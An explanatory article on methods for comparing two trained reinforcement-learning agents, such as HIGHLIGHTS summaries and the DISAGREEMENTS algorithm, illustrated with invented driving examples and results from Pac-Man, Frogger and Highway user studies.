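# Comparing reinforcement-learning agents by showing where their choices differ

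## Trained agents and why a score does not settle the choice

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and reward. The program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals. A program trained this way is called an agent. Such agents play video games, steer simulated cars and recommend treatments for patients. Two agents trained on the same task can earn similar totals and still behave differently, so somebody has to decide which one to use. A small line of research has produced methods developed to help with that decision. It grew out of work in 2018 on summarising a single agent's behaviour in short video clips. The methods search for situations in which two agents choose different actions and show a person, side by side, what happens next under each.

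### Two agents that drive

Two hypothetical agents each drive a car across the same city. The fast agent arrives sooner, while the cautious agent leaves more room around other road users.

At every step, each agent is in a state, made up of the car's position and speed and the positions of the other vehicles. The agent picks an action, such as braking or changing lane, and the car and the traffic move on to a new state. An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. A policy can fix a single action for each state or give each possible action a probability, as Saulières (2026) explains in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. A trajectory is a sequence of consecutive states and actions, such as ten seconds of recorded driving.

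The reward function is the rule that assigns the numerical reward an agent is trained to maximise. For a driving agent, it might subtract 1 for every minute on the road and a further amount for every close pass, in which the car goes by another road user with too little room. An agent's score is its total reward per trip, averaged over many trips.

During training, many agents also learn Q-values. A Q-value is the agent's estimate, which can be wrong, of the total future reward it will collect if it takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. Suppose both cars come up behind a slow lorry, and there is a short gap in the next lane. The fast agent's Q-values might be −12 for overtaking and −15 for staying put, so it overtakes. The cautious agent's might be −18 and −14, so it stays. Comparing the fast agent's −12 with the cautious agent's −14 does not show which move is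 better. Q-values depend on the training algorithm and the reward function, and those of two agents may not be on the same scale, as Amitai and Amir (2022) point out in *I Don't Think So*.

Most training also involves discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *t* steps from now is multiplied by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9 and each step lasts one minute, a penalty of 1 ten minutes from now counts as about 0.35.

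### Who has to choose

Amitai and Amir give the example of a buyer choosing among the smart home assistants or self-driving cars on the market. They note that such a choice often has no "ground truth", because agents may prioritise different outcomes and only some buyers will give up a little safety for speed.

Car owners already make a choice of roughly this sort. The manual for Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a driver-assistance system, lists five speed profiles. Sloth, the default, keeps the car under the speed limit. Chill stays in slower lanes, Standard matches the flow of traffic, Hurry drives faster and changes lanes more often, and Mad Max drives faster still and changes lanes even more often. These are settings within one product, but owners face a similar problem because they can't learn from a sentence about speed and lane changes how much room the car will leave a cyclist.

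Developers face the choice too, usually between agents that look more alike, but with more at stake. They train several versions of an agent with different reward functions or algorithm settings, and small changes can alter behaviour unexpectedly, especially in fields such as healthcare where the right reward function is not obvious. *Summarizing agent strategies* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2019) describes operators of search-and-rescue robots, who may have several autonomous systems available for one mission and little time to choose. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) examines how people who have corrected an agent's behaviour then decide whether to accept the updated version, which may be no better than the old one.

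### Fit to the user's goals

What is the chooser trying to find out? Solomon and colleagues give a definition for old and updated policies that works for any pair of agents. Let $R^H$ be the user's reward, a scoring rule that expresses what the user wants. It may differ from the reward function used in training. The value of a policy π to that user is

$$V^H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^H(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

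where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step *t*. In words: follow the policy, score every step by the user's reward, discount, and add up. The 𝔼 stands for an average over everything that might happen on the way, since traffic differs from trip to trip. Agent A fits the user's goals better than agent B when $V^H(A) > V^H(B)$.

The choice between agents can depend heavily on the user, as an example with invented numbers and no discounting shows. On an average trip, the fast agent takes 20 minutes and makes 2 close passes, while the cautious agent takes 25 minutes and makes none. Every user assigns a penalty of 1 to each minute, but users differ in the penalty they assign to a close pass.

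| | Minutes | Close passes | Cost at 1 per pass | Cost at 2.5 per pass | Cost at 5 per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast agent | 20 | 2 | 22 | 25 | 30 |
| Cautious agent | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

A user who penalizes each close pass by 1 should take the fast agent. Minutes and close passes count as negative rewards, so $V^H$ is −22 for the fast agent and −25 for the cautious one. A user who penalizes each close pass by 5 should take the cautious agent, at −25 against −30. The agents break even at a penalty of 2.5, because the fast agent saves five minutes but makes two close passes. If the developer had trained both agents with that penalty, their scores would tie, although each user has a clear reason to prefer one agent. With a penalty of 2, the fast agent would score one point higher, and the user whose penalty is 5 would be wrong to follow the ranking.

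Leaving discounting out is defensible here. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) remarks that undiscounted totals are generally considered correct for tasks that come to an end, as a car journey does, even though nearly everyone discounts during training because it helps the learning algorithm. In the example, discounting can change which agent suits a user. With γ at 0.9 per minute, the time penalty falls from 20 to about 8.8 for the fast agent and from 25 to about 9.3 for the cautious one, so the five minutes saved are worth only half a point. If both close passes happen in the first two minutes, they add 1.9 for the user who gives each a penalty of 1. The fast agent's total rises to 10.7, and the cautious agent becomes the better fit for a user who preferred the fast one without discounting. If the same two passes happen at the end of the trip,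 the fast agent is again the better fit.

Scoring real driving involves many more terms than minutes and close passes. Knox and colleagues list progress to the destination, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. They expect the proper weights for these terms to vary between vehicles, and even for one car in different regions. They also list the parties with an interest in how a car drives, from passengers and manufacturers to cyclists and regulators, and no single ranking of driving agents could be right for all of them.

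If users could write down $R^H$, they would not need to watch the agents drive. A computer could run both agents through thousands of simulated trips, average each one's totals and pick the agent with the higher average. But few people know how many extra minutes of travel they would accept to avoid a close pass. Knox and colleagues observe that people find it difficult to score trajectories consistently, but can sometimes easily say which of two is better. A method that shows two pieces of driving and asks which one the user prefers relies on that easier judgement.

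### When the training score is itself a bad guide

The training rewards discussed so far were reasonable but reflected someone else's priorities. A reward can also be a poor measure of good driving by anyone's standards. Reward design gets little attention in teaching. Knox and colleagues found that Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the standard textbook, has only four paragraphs on designing a reward without a known performance measure. All eight research teams that told the researchers how they designed their driving rewards had used trial and error, tuning the reward until the agent behaved acceptably.

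Knox and colleagues checked published reward functions for autonomous driving by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation, seven gave the crashing car the higher total. They then worked out how often a car could crash before driving scored no better than staying parked. For all nine functions, that crash rate was at least as high as their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Seven wrong rankings out of nine is a bad result on such an easy comparison, though the sample is small, dates from 2021 or earlier, and includes one function from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

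The cause is often a conflict between progress and safety. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which covers autonomous driving, describes how an agent stuck behind an obstacle may crash into it rather than wait, because the penalty for making no progress keeps growing while the collision penalty stays fixed. With the invented penalties used above, 1 per minute and, say, 30 per collision, crashing brings a lower total penalty than waiting out a 40-minute blockage if the crash ends the trip. The same review found no standard definition of progress. Some reward functions reward distance travelled and others reward velocity, acceleration or overtaking, so scores from different reward functions cannot be compared.

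### Why watching both agents is a poor substitute

*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018), the paper that started the work on video summaries, gives practical reasons against watching each agent work, even if scores are unreliable. Much of what an agent does is uninteresting, as when a self-driving car sits in traffic for an hour. Long recordings take time to watch, and viewers give up or stop paying attention and miss the moments that matter.

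In the driving example, if a close pass lasts five seconds, the two passes fill ten seconds of a 20-minute trip, less than 1 per cent of the recording. Close passes are also common compared with other things a buyer might worry about. If the fast agent did something alarming on one trip in a hundred, a viewer would have to watch about 300 trips, or 100 hours, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

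Watching only the start of play can mislead viewers. Amir and Amir showed 40 people pairs of agents playing a Pac-Man game and asked which agent should play on their behalf, with a small bonus for picking the better one. Some clips came from the start of play, as if the viewer had watched until she ran out of time. The odds of a right answer were about twelve times as high when people saw clips that an algorithm had selected for their importance as when they saw these opening clips. The opening clips were particularly misleading in what should have been the easiest comparison, between an agent trained for 200 games, with an average score of 2,262, and one trained for 2,000 games, with an average of 3,826. Amir and Amir suspect that the stronger agent took more risks early on. One participant expected its "risky turns" to end its game before the other agent's.

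A user also cannot work through the states one by one. A self-driving car's state combines speed, weather, road conditions, distances and readings from cameras, radar and laser sensors. Amir and colleagues point out that even an experienced driver has never met or considered many of the possible combinations, such as a child running after a bouncing ball or a tyre exploding on a nearby car. Anyone who judges an agent from clips is therefore extrapolating from a few states to a vast number of others, and the judgement depends heavily on which states the clips show.

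### Explaining a decision and describing a policy

Researchers who want to make agents understandable have mostly worked on a different problem, explaining single decisions. If a passenger asks why the fast agent overtook the lorry, an answer might highlight the parts of the camera image that most affected the choice, or show that the agent expected a higher total from overtaking. Researchers call this kind of explanation local. It is given after the decision and concerns a single state, so a passenger could get a good explanation of the overtaking and still not know how the same agent behaves at a school crossing.

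A global description of a policy covers what the agent would do across many states, and a user can have it before handing control to the agent. Amir and colleagues use a medical agent to show how this differs from a local explanation. A local explanation gives the reasons the agent prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient, while a global summary shows a range of patients in different conditions and the treatment the agent would assign to each. A hospital deciding whether to adopt the agent needs the global summary because it does not yet know which patients will arrive.

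The two kinds of explanation can be combined, for instance in a policy summary that gives a short reason for each decision it shows. But a person choosing between agents needs to understand two policies at once. Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents, with a 2024 cut-off, and found only two that compare policies. One looks for differences in the agents' performance, and the other for differences in their preferences.

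## Summarising each agent separately

Most methods for summarising behaviour produce separate summaries, which are sets of clips chosen for one agent without regard to any other. A person choosing between two agents therefore has to watch a short summary of each and compare them herself. Later researchers have built on HIGHLIGHTS, the algorithm that Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, and have also used it as a baseline.

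### How HIGHLIGHTS picks its clips

Some decisions matter more than others. Amir and Amir give the example of a car in a city, where it hardly matters which turn the car takes if the next one leads to a similar arrival time. Missing a motorway exit can cause a long delay. HIGHLIGHTS looks for moments of this kind in the agent's Q-values. The importance score of a state *s* is

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

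which is the gap between the action the agent rates highest and the one it rates lowest. A wide gap means that a wrong move would cost a lot of future reward, at least by the agent's own estimate.

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator, computes this score at every step and keeps a list of at most *k* clips. Any state can enter until the list is full. After that, a new state enters only if its score is higher than the lowest on the list, and its clip replaces the one with that lowest score. A viewer could learn very little from a single state, so the algorithm also saves the states around it. In the experiments, *k* was 5 and each clip ran for 40 states, made up of the important state, the 29 before it and the 10 after it. After adding a state, the algorithm waits 50 states before considering another, which keeps the clips from overlapping. It stops after 50 simulated games, and the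 five clips then on the list are the summary.

The method does all this while the agent plays, so it needs little memory or computing time, and developers could run it during training. But because of the waiting period, if the agent gets into mild trouble and then serious trouble 20 steps later, the algorithm can list the mild moment and never consider the serious one. A version that recorded every game first and chose moments afterwards could avoid this, and Amir and Amir think the change would be easy.

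The five highest-scoring states may also be nearly identical. A driving agent's summary could consist of five clips of pedestrians stepping off kerbs. Amir and Amir's variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the clip on the list that most resembles it and replaces that clip if the new state scores higher. Another pedestrian scene can then replace only a pedestrian clip, so a less important but different scene, such as a motorway merge, stays in the summary. The variant needs a measure of how similar two states are, such as the distance between the lists of numbers that describe them.

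### Which gap to measure

The fast car stuck behind the slow lorry in the driving example might have four possible actions, with Q-values of −12 for overtaking, −15 for staying put, −19 for braking hard and −52 for swerving onto the hard shoulder. The importance score is −12 − (−52) = 40. Almost all of that comes from the hard shoulder, which the agent was never going to use. Amir and Amir acknowledge that an agent with many possible actions will never consider the worst one, which makes it a poor point of comparison.

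Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, instead used the gap between the highest and second-highest Q-values. Amitai and Amir adopted the same score. Behind the lorry, the gap is −12 − (−15) = 3, so the decision counts as close. Changing the score can reverse the order of two states, as a second invented state shows.

| State | Q-values of the four actions | Highest minus lowest | Highest minus second-highest |
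|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the lorry | −12, −15, −19, −52 | 40 | 3 |
| Pedestrian steps out | −14, −44, −48, −50 | 36 | 30 |

In the second state, braking is the only good action. Most people would rather see how the car responds to the pedestrian, but the original score ranks the lorry higher. The newer score ranks the pedestrian higher, but it can also underrate important states. If steering round the pedestrian were nearly as good as braking, at −15 instead of −44, the score would drop from 30 to 1, even though the other two actions would still be as disastrous.

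### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir tested their summaries on three Pac-Man agents, trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The 400-game agent scored 2,732 points on average. The clips did not show the score. Each participant compared all three pairs of agents under each of three kinds of summary, making nine choices in all.

In the first experiment, HIGHLIGHTS had a smaller advantage over random clips than over clips from the start of play. The odds of a right answer were 2.38 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with random clips, so a person who would be right 60 per cent of the time with random clips would be right about 78 per cent with HIGHLIGHTS.

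That advantage was statistically significant for only one pair, the agents with 400 and 2,000 games of practice. Amir and Amir argue that the agents with 200 and 400 games play too similarly for any summary to help much, while those with 200 and 2,000 games differ so much that even random clips make the answer clear.

A second experiment, with 48 people, replaced the opening clips with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. This time HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for every pair (overall odds ratio 3.06), as did HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5.15). The diversity variant improved on the basic algorithm only for the hardest pair, 200 against 400 games, where the odds ratio was 4.2. People did worse with the basic summaries on that pair than they had in the first experiment, which makes the variant look better by comparison, but the difference between the two algorithms stayed significant when Amir and Amir pooled the data from both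 experiments.

In their explanations for the hard pair, many participants mentioned that the weaker agent got caught by ghosts in one clip, or that the stronger one ate some. They were right about which agent was better, but they were judging from one or two events, and five clips chosen for their importance don't show how often such events happen. If the algorithm had picked a clip of the stronger agent getting caught, the same reasoning would have misled them. Amir and Amir recognise this risk and propose that summaries show how likely each situation is.

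People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the first experiment, people comparing the 400-game and 2,000-game agents chose better after watching HIGHLIGHTS summaries than after watching random clips, but they were no more confident. In the second experiment, HIGHLIGHTS again improved people's choices without raising their confidence. For the easiest pair, the diversity variant made people more confident than the basic algorithm did, but not measurably more accurate. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers think a short summary is sufficient because they don't know what it left out.

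Participants also rated how helpful they found the summaries. Their preference for HIGHLIGHTS was significant only when the clips showed the 2,000-game agent. This may be because a skilled agent has more skills to show. Amir and Amir also suggest that a poorly trained agent's Q-values are inaccurate, which leads HIGHLIGHTS to select the wrong states. If so, the method works worst on poorly trained agents, which are the ones users most need to be warned about.

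### Other ways to choose the clips

Importance is one criterion among many. Sequeira and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, extracted several others from the record of an agent's training and play:

- states the agent visits very often or very rarely;
- states where it nearly always takes the same action, or where it spreads its choices over many actions;
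- states it values at least as highly as every state that can come next, or no more highly than any of them;
- the likeliest path from one of those low points to one of the high points.

They tested these on Frogger, a game in which the player guides frogs across a road and over a river on floating logs to reach lily pads. One agent played well. Another could see cars from further away and crossed so cautiously that it often ran out of moves. A third lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, twice the 5,000 it could earn by reaching a lily pad. In 2,000 test games, this agent never died in the river, but it never reached a lily pad.

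Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people and analysed the answers of 77. Each person saw six of eleven methods for choosing clips. For each method, they watched clips of all three agents and said whether each agent could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. The table gives the distance between people's relative ratings of the three agents and the agents' actual relative performance, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the worst possible.

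| Clips shown | Can reach advanced levels | Needs help |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent states | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Least frequent states | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Half frequent, half infrequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| States with the most predictable action | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Low points only | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One clip of every kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |

From summaries of frequent states, people judged perfectly how far each agent would get but judged badly which agents needed help. Rare states had the opposite effect. Combining frequent and rare states worked well, but combining all the criteria did not, and it left viewers less confident than any other summary. Clips with predictable actions badly misled people about where the wary agent spent its time (0.70 on a similar scale), although they appear best in this table. Sequeira and Gervasio conclude that no single criterion is enough for every agent and every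 question.

None of the eleven summaries explained the behaviour of the agent with the huge penalty for dying in the river. Viewers could see that it played badly, but they thought it needed practice about equally everywhere, when it actually struggled with jumping onto the logs. They couldn't tell that the agent had learned from its reward function to avoid the water.

Another approach is to simulate a viewer who watches the clips and then guesses how the agent would act in states they don't show. An algorithm can then choose the clips that make these guesses most accurate. This requires an assumption about how people guess. They might infer the agent's goal and work out which actions would achieve it, which corresponds to inverse reinforcement learning. Or they might look for the most similar state in the summary and expect the same action, which corresponds to imitation learning.

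Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, built summaries on each assumption and tested them on 147 people. In a simulator of HIV treatment, 78 per cent of participants described matching similar cases. Those who saw the summary built for imitation predicted 45 per cent of the agent's actions correctly, against 33 per cent with the other summary and 25 per cent for random guessing. In a simple grid world, where an agent moves between coloured tiles, people were about equally accurate with either summary (38 and 37 per cent). Their accuracy differed more by how they said they had reasoned. The 20 who described inferring the agent's goal got 66 per cent right, and the 11 who described matching got 27 per cent. These groups are small, and participants were not assigned to them, so those who inferred the goal may simply have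 been better at the task.

The simulated viewers were much more accurate than the real ones, and they did best with summaries built for their own way of reasoning. In *Toward Robust Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that some summaries of Pac-Man and HIV-treatment agents still worked fairly well for a simulated viewer who reasoned the other way, but none did in the grid world. The risk of designing a summary without knowing how a particular user will reason therefore depends on the task.

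Researchers have also added explanations of the agent's choices to the clips. In an earlier study of HIGHLIGHTS summaries, saliency maps, which mark the parts of the picture an agent attends to, helped viewers little. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) reports a substantial gain in understanding from adding a breakdown of the agent's expected reward by source.

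All of these displays require behaviour that a person can watch. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a survey, notes that summaries suit visual tasks but are a poor fit for agents such as personal assistants. A buyer comparing smart home assistants would need a different kind of display.

### Why two good summaries can make a bad comparison

Suppose a user asks for separate summaries of the fast car and the cautious car. Both cars brake for pedestrians, and both rate those moments as far more important than any others. The summaries could then contain ten clips of emergency stops, five from each car, with no visible difference between the cars. Amitai and Amir note more generally that reaching a goal or escaping danger is likely to matter to any competent agent, so two good agents may rank the same states highest and act alike in them, even if their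 policies differ in many other states.

The clip of the lorry, where the two cars act differently, may never appear in either summary. The fast car rates overtaking 3 points above staying put, while the cautious car rates staying put 4 points above overtaking. If both cars rate every other option lower still, the gap between the highest and second-highest ratings is tiny for each car, and the clip lands near the bottom of both lists.

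This will happen regularly with similar agents. Suppose two agents' Q-values are on the same scale and differ by at most ε for every action in every state. If agent 1 prefers action *a* in some state and agent 2 prefers action *b*, then agent 2 rates *b* at least as high as *a*. Each action's rating differs by at most ε between the agents, so agent 1 can rate *a* at most 2ε above *b*. The gap between agent 1's two best actions is therefore at most 2ε, and the same holds for agent 2. The closer the agents' estimates are, the lower this score must be wherever they disagree.

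The original score has no such ceiling, because the worst action can be terrible even when the best two are close. It might well include the lorry, but the reason would be the hard shoulder, which would raise the score of every other stretch of road that has one by a similar amount.

Separate summaries can also fail when the situations they show have too little in common. If one summary shows a car merging in heavy rain and the other shows a car squeezing past roadworks, the user cannot tell how either agent would have handled the other's situation. When Amitai and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS on Frogger agents, some viewers thought the strongest agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping back and forth between logs. Those viewers could not see what the weaker agent would have done on the same logs.

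Letting each agent's Q-values decide what goes into its own summary has a deeper problem. If a car's training reward contained no penalty for close passes, passing a cyclist closely would have almost the same Q-value as leaving plenty of room, so the closeness of the pass would not raise the state's importance score. A user who cares about cyclists might then be reassured by a summary that shows none. Amir and Amir anticipate a milder form of the problem, in which a weak agent fails to recognise states that people would consider important, and they suggest combining the importance scores of several agents. That would help if at least one agent's Q-values reflected how much room it gave cyclists.

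At the end of their 2018 paper, Amir and Amir suggested that a user comparing two agents might be helped more by states where the agents act differently than by a separate summary of each. A year later, Amir and colleagues listed disagreement between policies as a criterion for choosing states, alongside importance, variety and the likelihood of encountering a state. In their example, search-and-rescue robots prioritise tasks differently, and the operator sees the different decisions they make in similar key states.

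## Finding and ranking the states where two agents act differently

Amitai and Amir turned that suggestion into an algorithm they named DISAGREEMENTS. It takes two trained agents and produces a disagreement summary, a set of paired clips in which both agents face the same state and then act differently.

The DISAGREEMENTS algorithm looks for disagreement states, which are states $s$ where the two agents choose different actions ($\pi_1(s) \neq \pi_2(s)$). A driving environment has far too many states to check them all, so the algorithm checks only those that come up while one of the agents is in control.

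### Branching and rewinding

One agent, the leader, controls the simulation. At every step, the algorithm also looks up what the other agent would do in the same state. As long as the two choices match, the leader carries on. When they differ, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. It saves the state.
2. It hands control to the other agent for *h* steps and records where that agent goes.
3. It resets the simulator to the saved state.
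4. It lets the leader take the action it had chosen and continue to the next disagreement.

Suppose the fast agent leads and comes up behind the slow lorry. It would overtake, while the cautious agent would stay behind. The algorithm saves the state, lets the cautious agent drive behind the lorry for ten steps, and then puts every vehicle back where it was. The fast agent then overtakes, and its next ten steps become the other half of the pair. If the agents disagree again a moment later, for example about when to pull back in, the algorithm makes another branch there.

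After ten simulated episodes, the agents swap roles and the process repeats. The leader's choices determine which states come up, so a single pass would cover only the situations that one agent gets into. If the cautious agent never drives close to the car in front, a pass that it leads will miss any disagreements about how to act when tailgating. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), which tries to isolate differences in preference, uses the same branching procedure to collect disagreements.

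Putting one agent into states that another has reached can also mislead. The fast agent may steer into a gap so tight that the cautious agent would never enter it. Anything the cautious agent then does differently counts as a disagreement, even though someone who owned only the cautious car would never see that situation. The cautious agent may also choose badly there, because it had little practice with such gaps in training. Viewers therefore need to know which agent was driving up to that point.

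Amitai and Amir ran the algorithm on Frogger and on Highway, a simulator of a busy multi-lane road. The Highway agent can change lane to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing, and it has no destination. They used these settings:

| Setting | Frogger | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Clips in a summary (*k*) | 5 | 5 |
| States in each clip (*l*) | 10 | 20 |
| States after the disagreement (*h*) | 5 | 10 |
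| Simulated episodes per leader | 10 | 10 |
| Most states that two clips may share | 3 | 5 |

A Frogger clip therefore contains four states before the disagreement, the disagreement state itself and five states after it.

### Ranking disagreements by where they lead

Ten episodes can produce far more disagreements than anyone would watch, so the algorithm needs an importance score. In the first version of their paper, from February 2021, Amitai and Amir described a score called "Better Than You", which measures how strongly the agents disagree when they choose different actions. An agent's confidence in an action is defined as that action's Q-value divided by the sum of the Q-values of all available actions. The score is the gap between the leader's confidence in its own action and its confidence in the other agent's action, plus the same gap for the other agent. If the leader's confidence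 is 0.6 in its own action and 0.2 in the other agent's, and the other agent's confidence is 0.5 in its own action and 0.3 in the leader's, the score is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

This definition of confidence fails when Q-values are negative, as they all are in the driving example. Behind the lorry, the fast agent's four Q-values add up to −98. Its confidence in overtaking would be 12/98, or 0.12, while its confidence in swerving onto the hard shoulder, the action it rates worst, would be 52/98, or 0.53.

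Amitai and Amir scored a disagreement by comparing the states that the two agents reach *h* steps after it. A score based only on the state where the agents first act differently would rank some disagreements too high. For example, one agent may pass a vehicle on the left and the other on the right, and each may rate the other's choice as poor, but a few steps later both may be in the same place with nothing lost.

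Both agents' estimates go into this comparison, so they have to be on a common scale. The published algorithm rescales each agent's Q-values using the lowest and highest values that agent has:

$$Q'(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - Q_{\min}}{Q_{\max} - Q_{\min}}$$

The agent's worst Q-value becomes 0 and its best becomes 1. An agent's value for a state is its highest rescaled Q-value there, and the joint value *V*(*s*) is the sum of the two agents' values. If the leader ends up in state $s_L$ and the other agent in state $s_D$, the importance of the disagreement is

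$$\text{Im} = |V(s_L) - V(s_D)|$$

Amitai and Amir call this last-state importance. It ranges from 0 to 2. The table applies it to two invented disagreements, with the fast agent leading in both.

| Where each agent ends up | Fast agent's value | Cautious agent's value | Joint value | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *At the lorry* | | | | **0.8** |
| Fast agent: clear road ahead | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | |
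| Cautious agent: still behind the lorry | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | |
| *At a junction* | | | | **0** |
| Fast agent: on the motorway | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 | |
| Cautious agent: on a quiet road | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | |

At the lorry, both agents rate the clear road higher, and the disagreement scores 0.8. At the junction, each agent strongly prefers the road it took. The two roads have equal joint values, so the disagreement scores 0 and would rank last.

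### Conflicts that the score can hide

Amitai and Amir point out that the score is high when both agents agree that one end state is good and the other poor. They do not discuss the opposite case, but the formula has an awkward consequence for anyone choosing between agents with different goals. Let $d_L$ be the amount by which the leader prefers its own end state to the other agent's, and $d_D$ the amount by which the other agent prefers its own. Rearranging the terms gives

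$$\text{Im} = |d_L - d_D|$$

At the junction, both preferences are 0.6 and cancel out. At the lorry, $d_L$ is 0.5 and $d_D$ is −0.3, because the cautious agent rates its own end state below the other agent's, so the two preferences add together. The ranking therefore favours disagreements in which both agents judge the same outcome to be worse, and it can rank a pure conflict of goals very low.

That suits a comparison of a skilled Frogger player with a clumsy one trained on the same rewards, since the user wants to see the clumsy one get into trouble. It suits Highway less well, because Amitai and Amir gave their Highway agents different reward functions. One rewarded speed, and another rewarded distance from other vehicles. They still ranked these agents' disagreements with the same score.

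Adding the two preferences instead of subtracting them would reverse the order, with the junction scoring 1.2 and the lorry 0.2. The sum would be a poor way to find blunders, so a developer who doesn't know in advance how the agents differ might want a few clips from each ranking. Amitai and Amir list testing other importance scores as future work.

The cautious agent may stay behind the lorry, even though it rates the clear road higher, because overtaking requires a close pass and it expects a penalty for that. Once the pass is over, the penalty no longer affects how the agent rates its state. Last-state importance uses only the value of the final state and leaves out every reward and penalty collected on the way there. If the fast agent squeezes past a cyclist at the third step and has an open road by the tenth, the close pass does not lower the joint value of its end state. The viewer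 may still notice the pass if the summary includes the clip.

Crashes cause a related problem, because Amitai and Amir compare only branches of similar length and a crash can end an episode after two steps. Their pseudocode has no step for a branch that stops early. Anyone implementing the method has to assign the crash a value or fill in the missing steps, because discarding short branches would remove the clips that users most need to see.

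### Putting two agents on one scale

In the 2021 version, Amitai and Amir divided each agent's Q-values by their largest absolute value, which gave numbers between −1 and 1. The min-max formula makes fuller use of the scale, because each agent's values run from 0 to 1. It still cannot ensure that the same difference in scaled values means the same for both agents.

Suppose the fast agent's Q-values run from −60 to 0. Its −12 for overtaking becomes 0.8 and its −15 for staying put becomes 0.75. If the developer had set a much larger penalty for one rare kind of crash, so that the lowest Q-value was −300, the same two values would become 0.96 and 0.95. The agent would still overtake lorries, but the gap between its options would shrink from 0.05 to 0.01.

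A change of this kind can move a disagreement far up the ranking. If the cautious agent's preference at the junction shrank to a fifth, from 0.6 to 0.12, the two preferences would no longer cancel out and the importance would rise from 0 to 0.48, even though the junction and both agents' choices there would be the same.

Two agents' values may not be comparable even when the agents share a reward function. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) trains controllers that decide when an AI system should consult a stronger model, using three random seeds per benchmark. It compares the learned values of different actions within one state and advises against comparing absolute values across seeds. Last-state importance conflicts with that advice because it adds two agents' values and compares the sums for two different states.

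### From a ranked list to a video

Agents that disagree at one step often disagree at the next, so the five highest-scoring disagreements could all come from the same overtaking manoeuvre. To avoid this repetition, DISAGREEMENTS rejects a clip if it begins or ends in the same state as one already chosen, or shares more than the permitted number of states with it. It also rejects clips in which both agents are in the same state just before the end, because their paths have rejoined.

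These rules remove near-copies of a scene, but not different scenes of the same type. Five scenes with a lorry, each from a different trip, would share no states and could fill the summary. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, a variant of HIGHLIGHTS that compares states by similarity, would be better at keeping out such repeats. Amitai and Amir list further work on diversity and sorting disagreements into types as next steps.

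Each clip shows both agents in the same picture, one marked with a red rectangle and the other with a black one. They move together until the disagreement and then separate. Each clip fades in and out so that viewers can tell where it starts and ends. For the first Frogger study, Amitai and Amir slowed the videos down because following two frogs at once is hard. Viewers got two videos of five clips each, one with each agent as leader.

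A shared picture works if the agents are small figures on a fixed background. On a real road, one car's actions affect the others. For example, a van may brake for the fast car but keep its speed behind the cautious one. After a few steps, the traffic around the two cars differs, which is hard to show in one picture. Two pictures side by side would solve that, but viewers would have to look back and forth.

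### A world that can be reset

The method depends on a simulator that can return to an earlier state. A developer can reset a simulated motorway thousands of times, but a doctor cannot undo a week of treatment to try another drug on the same patient. If the simulator contains chance events, such as other drivers changing lane at random, it should repeat the same events in both branches. Otherwise one agent may end up worse off just because a lorry happened to pull out in front of it.

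The algorithm also has to query both policies in any state and read both sets of Q-values. Developers comparing two versions of their own agent have all of this, but a buyer choosing between cars from rival manufacturers does not. The manufacturers would have to agree on a common simulator before anyone could make the clips.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. If an episode lasts 200 steps and the agents disagree at 40 of them, running a ten-step branch from each disagreement adds 400 steps and triples the length of the simulation. In *Policy Optimization with Sparse Global Contrastive Explanations*, Yao, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) use a more thorough search that can branch again inside a branch. It finds disagreements that arise only after an earlier one, but the simulation grows exponentially with the number of splits, so they limit that number. They report that the search often finds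 enough disagreements with a low limit.

### Near-ties and random choices

Amitai and Amir require both agents to always choose the action with the highest Q-value. Disagreement is therefore binary, even when an agent is almost indifferent between actions. If one agent's Q-values for two lanes are −12.0 and −12.1, and the other's are −12.1 and −12.0, the agents disagree, although a little more training might have reversed either choice.

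Small estimation errors can produce many different policies in this way. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that a planner that always took the action with the highest estimated Q-value produced 168 different policies in 500 runs on the same problem, while a planner with a tolerance of 0.03 produced only 12. The test problem seems well suited to showing the effect, since it contains a chain of near-ties, but the effect can distort any comparison that counts disagreements, because two copies of one agent, trained the same way, might disagree in hundreds of states.

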